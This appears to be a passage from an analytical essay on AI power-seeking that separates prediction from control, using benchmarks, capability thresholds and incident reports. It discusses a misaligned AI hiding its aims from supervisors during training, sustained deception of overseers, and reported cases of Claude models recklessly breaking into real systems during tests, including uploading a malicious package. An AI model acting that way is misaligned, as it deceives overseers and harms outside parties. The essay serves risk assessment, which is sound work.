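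None of these tests measured prediction and control separately, so they can't show which causes the change. But they suggest that what a training method rewards can matter at least as much as how capable it makes the model.

### Power that comes from position

A sceptic might say that neither the ability to predict nor the ability to control explains who has power. Presidents and billionaires have it because of their offices, property and followers, and most physicists lack it. On this view, an AI will have about as much power as institutions give it.

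The formal measures partly support the sceptic. Locking two of the three rooms at the fork lowers the hallway's POWER from 3/4 to 1/2, even for a perfect agent, and makes turning right best for only half of goals. An incentive to seek power does not give an AI the ability to gain it, so *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) makes separate claims about whether many goals create that incentive and whether a misaligned AI could gain control of "key levers of power".

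People might even lose a dangerous amount of power to AI without any system seeking it. Turner imagines companies deploying thousands of narrow AI systems that compete for people's attention and money. Each does a limited job, but together they become almost impossible to remove. Turner doesn't expect events to unfold exactly this way.

But a capable system can discover new affordances, as GPT-4o did when it found an administrator's password on a hidden page. Turner adds that an advanced AI might think far faster than people and run copies of itself on thousands of computers. Institutions also tend to give more access to whoever gets good results. Tarsney expects people to build increasingly agentic systems because systems that can carry out complex plans on their own would be worth so much money. The objection is therefore strong against the idea that intelligence turns into power by itself,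 but it is a weaker reason to ignore ability, because ability affects which affordances a system gets and how it uses them.

### What power-seeking requires

We can see what the arguments need by removing one ingredient at a time from the fork.

| What is missing | What changes at the fork | How often the agent turns right |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The agent looks far ahead and knows the layout | For 3/4 of goals |
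| A goal | All states are equally good | No preference |
| A long horizon | Only the next state counts | For 1/2 of goals |
| Prediction | The agent doesn't know where either turn leads | Half the time, by chance |
| Means to act | Two of the three rooms are locked | For 1/2 of goals |

Measures of control, and POWER in particular, explain what a power-seeking agent is trying to gain. A prediction score can't do this, since a forecaster with perfect log loss and no goal has no use for options. But an agent's skill at prediction determines whether it recognises valuable options when it has them. The agent at the fork needs only a rough idea of what lies in each direction, while an agent dealing with people needs to predict much more. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* argues that a misaligned AI would probably hide its aims until training is over, which requires it to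 predict what its supervisors would penalise. Skill at prediction would then make the power-seeking more effective and harder to detect.

These ingredients are enough for an agent to avoid shutdown or gather money in the simple worlds of the theorems. To threaten humanity, it would also need goals that left it willing to harm people on a vast scale to gain more power. Theorems about the number of available options cannot show how likely an agent is to have such goals.

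## Where AI systems are strong at one ability and weak at the other

An AI that could threaten people by seeking power would have to be good at both prediction and control. Some existing narrow systems are excellent at one and have almost no ability at the other. It is harder to tell how good general-purpose models are at each, partly because nearly every test of them requires some of both.

### Narrow systems at the extremes

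Google DeepMind's hurricane model is close to a pure predictor. According to the company's *WeatherNext* (2026), the model was trained on nearly 20 terabytes of global atmospheric data and records of almost 5,000 past storms. It predicts a storm's track, strength and wind pattern up to 15 days ahead. On storms from 2023 and 2024, its three-day forecasts were on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. It now produces 1,000 scenarios for each storm, so if hurricane-force winds reach a town in 200 of them, forecasters can put the town's risk at about 20 percent.

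DeepMind's model also predicts hurricane tracks better than the experts who use it. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that by early September, the model's track forecasts for the 2026 season were up to 30 percent more accurate at five days than the US National Hurricane Center's official ones. Their forecasts of storm strength were about equally accurate. When Hurricane Isaias formed in October, conventional models first predicted that it would head towards southeastern Louisiana. DeepMind's model correctly predicted from the start that it would hit the western Florida Panhandle, according to *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026).

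The model's accuracy gives it no control over a storm. Its forecasts do influence people, because officials rely partly on forecasters when deciding whom to evacuate. Lowry explains that forecasters don't simply pass on the model's latest output because its predicted track can jump back and forth every six or twelve hours. Nobody can evacuate a city on that schedule, so the Center changes its forecast gradually, accepting some loss of accuracy to make the forecast more useful to people who have to act on it.

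Chess engines are strong at control and only partly weak at prediction. Stockfish's programmers gave it the exact rules of chess, so it can compute exactly which position each move leads to. It is much worse at predicting people, because it plans for the best possible reply, which is a poor forecast of what a beginner will do. This barely hurts its play, since a worse reply only makes winning easier. A beginner's teacher might predict the beginner's moves far better than Stockfish does and still lose to Stockfish.

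### Evidence that the two abilities rise together

General-purpose language models that are better at prediction have usually been better at other things too. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024), the best-known evidence for this, compared how many bits per character various models needed to compress text with their scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). Fewer bits mean better prediction, so a perfect straight-line relationship would give a correlation of −1.

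| Benchmark | What the model does | Correlation with bits per character | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Picks the most plausible continuation of a passage | −0.881 | 78% |
| TriviaQA | Answers trivia questions | −0.951 | 90% |
| MMLU | Answers multiple-choice exam questions | −0.890 | 79% |

Measuring compression on textbooks instead of web pages strengthened the correlation for MMLU to −0.930. This makes sense because many MMLU questions come from exams and textbooks. On each coding benchmark, the correlation was between −0.9 and −1.

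However, in most of these tests a model gives one answer to one question, without acting, seeing what happens and acting again. The results therefore connect one kind of prediction with another, and are weaker evidence about control. Coding tests come closer to measuring control, since a program does something when it runs. *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025) examines whether the same relationship extends to code, which has strict rules and reusable parts that ordinary prose lacks.

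Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, tried to use simpler measures to predict how well models would perform as agents. They checked six methods against the records of 38 models. Their chosen method uses a model's release date to estimate its Elo rating, then uses that rating to estimate its success on agent tasks. The Elo rating is a score based on how often people prefer the model's answers to those of other chatbots. They forecast that by the start of 2026 the best agents would solve 87 percent of the problems in SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, and that agents whose developers had made little effort to bring out their abilities would solve 54 percent.

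That 33-point gap shows that the surrounding software matters as well as the model. The method also starts from a release date, so it would work for almost any two abilities that improved steadily over the same years, and it doesn't show that better prediction produces better agents.

The research group Epoch AI compared models' rankings on 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two tests of mathematics, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. If models' abilities were largely separate, we would expect a much bigger difference between the two.

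Epoch AI warns that correlations tend to be higher when the models come from a wide range of years, because newer models are better at almost everything. These higher correlations can be misleading.

| Model | Year | Prediction score | Control score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2023 | 20 | 30 |
| B | 2023 | 30 | 20 |
| C | 2026 | 70 | 80 |
| D | 2026 | 80 | 70 |

Across all four models, the correlation between prediction and control is 0.92, but within each year the model that predicts better is worse at control. Choosing between C and D by prediction score would therefore select the worse agent.

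Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds a hint of such a split using principal component analysis, which looks for groups of scores that rise and fall together. One large component accounts for most of the variation in scores, and models that score high on it do well at nearly everything. A second, much smaller component seems to pick out models that are "good at agentic tasks, but bad at vision", and perhaps also bad at mathematics. This second component is the "Claudiness" of the title, named after Anthropic's Claude models.

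This second component is the closest thing in the data to a separate factor for control, but it is barely larger than random numbers would produce. The method forces it to be uncorrelated with the first component, so if skill at acting had risen exactly in step with everything else, it would count entirely as general capability and would not appear in the second component. Companies also choose which skills to train, so a model that is good at agentic tasks and bad at vision may reflect its developer's priorities more than any natural division between abilities.

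Researchers could test more directly whether prediction and control rise together by comparing the same models' effective empowerment with their log loss, preferably using models released at about the same time. Song and colleagues point out that if every goal were equally likely, an agent with more influence over the future would collect more reward on average. Their empowerment estimates rose with success on most of the websites they tested.

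### Forecasts and long tasks

Forecasting benchmarks are the purest tests of prediction for general models, because the model's answers don't affect the outcome. The model gives probabilities for real events, such as an election result, and researchers score them once the outcome is known, often by the squared difference between the probability and what happened. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and lower is better. But if the model may search for news first, it has to decide what to look for, so the test also involves some planning.

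*Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) argues that more capable language models make worse forecasts when it matters most. If so, an average over many easy questions could hide this exception to the general pattern. A developer who used forecasting skill to measure progress would have to report the important cases separately.

By contrast, progress on tests of long tasks has been very fast. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes half of the time. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons are now doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

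A time horizon mainly measures control, since the model has to edit files, run programs and recover from its own mistakes. But the score also depends on prediction, because a model can't debug a program without some idea of what each change will do. When a model fails, we can't tell from the time horizon whether weak control or weak prediction caused the failure.

METR also set tasks that no program could mark. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing a test requires choosing and making something, while scoring an argument requires only a judgement. The models were weak at both, which suggests that what matters is whether a program can check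 the work. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply when it can't. The gap may be closing, since the newer Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier.

Time horizons also need careful interpretation, because the time a task takes people is an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them two minutes. A model can therefore extend its time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

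ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how much the results depend on uncertain estimates of how long people take to complete tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were less certain, because a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 27-hour horizon, for example, could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

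Some evidence suggests that a model can be very good at controlling a well-defined piece of software and much less good at a messy research project. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time inside two companies with estimates based on benchmark scores. The estimated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The estimates are extrapolations from an index of many benchmarks, not METR's own measurements, so the gap doesn't show that METR measured its tasks badly.

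That weakness might itself be a failure of prediction. A model that works on a colleague's vague request has to predict what the colleague would accept. If it guesses wrong, it may carry out its plan perfectly and still fail the task.

### From passive puzzles to interactive games

Two of the ARC Prize Foundation's tests might separate prediction from control. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describes the earlier versions of ARC-AGI as measuring "passive fluid intelligence", and the third as challenging agents to adapt to unfamiliar surroundings. In ARC-AGI-2, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. People take about five minutes per puzzle on average.

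ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple video games. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and has at most seven kinds of action, including "undo" (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026, *ARC-AGI-3*). Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The player has to explore, work out how the game behaves and what counts as winning, and plan how to win.

The score for each level is the ratio of a strong human player's number of actions to the AI's, squared, up to a limit. An AI that needs twice as many actions as the human scores 25 percent, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1 percent. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level is worth 1/15 of the score and the last is worth 5/15.

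When the test came out in March 2026, people could solve every game, while the best AI model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 percent. Completing only the first level of every five-level game at human speed would have earned 6.7 percent. Yet the foundation wrote at the time that models "excel at reasoning", citing their progress on ARC-AGI-2. Models that were good at working out rules from examples seemed almost unable to find rules by acting.

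The gap depended heavily on the software around the model, known as a harness. In one early trial, Opus 4.6 scored zero on a game without a harness and 97.1 percent with one that researchers at Duke had built. On a different game it scored zero either way. The foundation excluded specially built harnesses from its official results because a high score might reflect the intelligence of the people who designed them. This rule is fair for measuring general ability but less suitable for measuring danger, since a company or criminal could use whatever harness worked.

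Even a general-purpose harness can make a large difference. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described the company's surprise that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved a longstanding problem in mathematics, did so badly at small puzzle games. Its score tripled after OpenAI enabled two settings, one that let the model keep its reasoning from one turn to the next and one that condensed the record when it got too long. The model then completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

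By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7 percent on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model saves, and 99.9 percent with one that preserves its reasoning, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100 percent in November with a harness that also preserves reasoning. Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, quotes ARC Prize's scores for GPT-6.2 Astra of 70.3 percent on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness and 95.8 percent on ARC-AGI-2.

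| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | Not reported |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The two columns for each Astra model describe the same network with the same knowledge. With the standard harness, the model keeps only a few notes from one move to the next, so part of what looked like weak control was a failure to retain a world model it had already worked out. ARC Prize observed that GPT-6 Astra turned each unfamiliar game into a compact set of logical rules, with its own shorthand for tracking the state of play and planning moves. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of levels. It seems to have acted well in large part because it predicted well.

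*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes two systems that can be compared unusually directly because they use the same open model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. For ARC-AGI-2, several agents separately write and test programs that might transform the grids, and another agent revises their answers. For ARC-AGI-3, each agent tries a few actions at a time to test its ideas about the rules, then saves the confirmed rules, the rejected ideas and any useful scripts in files. The ARC-AGI-2 system scored 87.22 percent and the ARC-AGI-3 system scored 75.56 percent.

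That 12-point difference doesn't measure how much worse the model is at control, because the two benchmarks are scored differently. The ARC-AGI-2 score measures correct answers, while the ARC-AGI-3 score also depends on how many actions the system takes. A system that completed every ARC-AGI-3 level with 15 percent more actions than the human baseline would score about 76. Frieder concludes that many separate design and training choices produced the results, rather than any single component.

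Neither test isolates one ability. The ARC-AGI-2 system must decide which programs to write and test, and ARC-AGI-3 gives a single score for prediction, exploration and planning together. Familiarity with similar puzzles may also have raised scores on ARC-AGI-2. The foundation noticed that Google's Gemini 3 used the correct ARC colour code in its reasoning although nobody had mentioned the code or the test, which suggests that its training had included such puzzles.

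Researchers could use the same games to test the abilities separately. They could show a model a recording of somebody playing and score the probabilities it gives to the next screen, which would test prediction without requiring it to choose actions. They could also give it the complete rules and the goal, then count its moves, which would test planning without requiring it to discover them. A model that did well on both tests but badly at the ordinary game would probably be poor at exploring.

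For AI risk, the speed of the change matters more than the remaining gap. Anyone who argued in March that models were safe because they couldn't cope with unfamiliar surroundings would have had to withdraw the argument by September. The ability also spread quickly to systems that other people can run. Faisal reports that the winner of the foundation's ARC-AGI-3 competition scored 72.56 percent, and that all the winning systems are open source and work offline.

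### Strong agents that guess

Some of the best agents are bad at declining to answer questions they can't answer correctly. The testing firm Artificial Analysis reports in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra, at its highest level of effort, gave wrong answers to 59 percent of such questions on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. In the firm's October results, the figure was 50 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, but 11 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon.

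Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 questions out of 100. The first guesses on 59 percent of the rest and gives about 24 wrong answers, while the second guesses on 4 percent and gives about two. A person who relied on the first would be wrong much more often, even though both models have the same knowledge.

The test doesn't quite show that this system is strong at control and weak at prediction, though it looks that way. Suppose a model internally assigns its best answer a 30 percent chance of being right. If a correct answer earns a point and a wrong answer loses nothing, it should guess. If a wrong answer loses a point, guessing loses 0.4 points on average, so it should decline. A high rate of guessing could therefore come from poor probabilities or from a habit of answering whatever the probabilities are. Earlier experiments found a similar gap between models' knowledge and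 their actions.

Asking each model for probabilities and scoring the answers with log loss would distinguish the two explanations. The difference matters because further training may easily correct a habit, but a model that can't estimate how likely its answers are to be right would be a poor guardrail, even if it played games well.

### Harms that need knowledge and harms that need action

An AI that only answers questions can still contribute to serious harm, but someone else has to act on its answers. How much the answers help that person depends on how hard the remaining steps are.

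Putting knowledge into practice can be very hard in biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of tasks. The models presumably knew a great deal about laboratory methods, but a novice with good instructions still has to handle the equipment and notice when something has gone wrong.

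The trial offers only limited reassurance. If half the novices had help from AI and one in ten of the others succeeded, even a doubling of the success rate to one in five would probably not have been statistically significant. The models tested are also more than a year old. An experienced biologist who lacked only one piece of information might benefit more from AI than a novice who needed to learn everything.

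Cryptography is different because knowledge can become a working program without laboratory work. *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026) reports that each company, while testing unreleased models, separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the methods that protect the internet. The companies say the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer US standards for resisting quantum computers. They have not named the methods or explained how to attack them, and both are moving to the newer standards sooner than planned. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery is valid and concerns methods now in use, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (The Record, December 2026).

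An AI could have made this dangerous discovery without breaking into anything, even if it could only write answers to mathematical questions. Limiting its means of acting on the world would therefore not have been enough. The safeguard against misuse is the companies' decision to keep the details secret. A predictor without goals would also need its dangerous answers withheld, which the Scientist AI's guardrail is meant to do.

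The discovery took more than prediction, because finding a new result in mathematics means choosing which ideas to pursue. But all of those choices could take place inside a calculation, so the only risk to the outside world came from what somebody might do with the result.

Other harms happen only if the AI itself acts. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examines four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the internet. In one case, a model uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, but judged that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Meta and Google have also confirmed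 that their models entered real companies' systems during tests.

These incidents required skill at control and an option the testers hadn't meant to provide. The models were pursuing tasks people had given them, so the incidents didn't depend on the general tendency to seek power that researchers have tried to measure.

The models' beliefs also mattered. A careful agent that gave more weight to the evidence that the systems were real would have stopped, so better prediction could have prevented the harm. But this would have worked only if the agent cared whether the systems were real, because an indifferent agent would have broken in even if it was certain they were.

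| Harm | What the AI contributes | What else has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| A novice makes a dangerous organism | Instructions and advice | The novice has to do the laboratory work |
| A thief uses a weakness in encryption | The mathematical discovery | The thief has to turn it into a working attack |
| A model breaks into real systems during a test | The whole attack | Someone has to leave a connection open |
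| An AI deceives its supervisors for months | Forecasts of their reactions, and a plan that adapts to them | The supervisors have to keep trusting it |

For the first two harms, the natural warning sign is a measure of what the AI knows, even if it is a poor agent. For the third, what the AI can do on its own matters more. The fourth requires the AI to be strong in both abilities, and a weakness in either would make the deception more likely to fail.

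### What developers' thresholds measure

AI companies already measure some of these dangers separately. They set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and promise stronger precautions when a model reaches one. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, a lower one for existing weapons and a higher one for new weapons. In its *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), the company treated that model as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that the more advanced Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one.

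These thresholds mostly measure knowledge that affects the world through a user's actions. Whether a model passes the lower one depends on who uses it, because advice that is useless to a novice may be valuable to someone with a laboratory and years of training. Log loss or an exam score can't settle whether the model passes. A trial like Hong and colleagues' comes closer because it measures what people achieve with the model's help.

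Thresholds for AI research are closer to measures of control, since a model that automated research would have to choose experiments, run them and decide what to do next. METR (2026) examined Mythos 5.2 before its release and found it substantially better than the earlier Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. METR was uncertain but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. METR's evidence came largely from what Anthropic's staff told it and from one task, based on a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Anthropic could suggest changes to the text, though METR approved the final version.

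A model could have a large effect on research without fully automating it. Newsroom America reports that another METR study in November found that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. If so, much of the effect comes from people working with AI systems, and a threshold based on what a model can do alone would miss it.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in its 2025 version, made a similar distinction between what a person can do with a model and what the model can do by itself. Its "high" threshold for biology included meaningful help for novices who wanted to create known threats. For cybersecurity, the threshold included automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target.

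All these judgements depend on how hard the testers try. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 or 99.9 percent on the same games depending on how much of its reasoning the harness preserved, so a safety test that used the weaker harness could badly underestimate a model. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's decision about the biology threshold but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. Testers can reduce the problem by using the best harness available and allowing a margin for better ones. They would still have to repeat the tests after release, because others may find a way to turn what a model already knows into something it can do.
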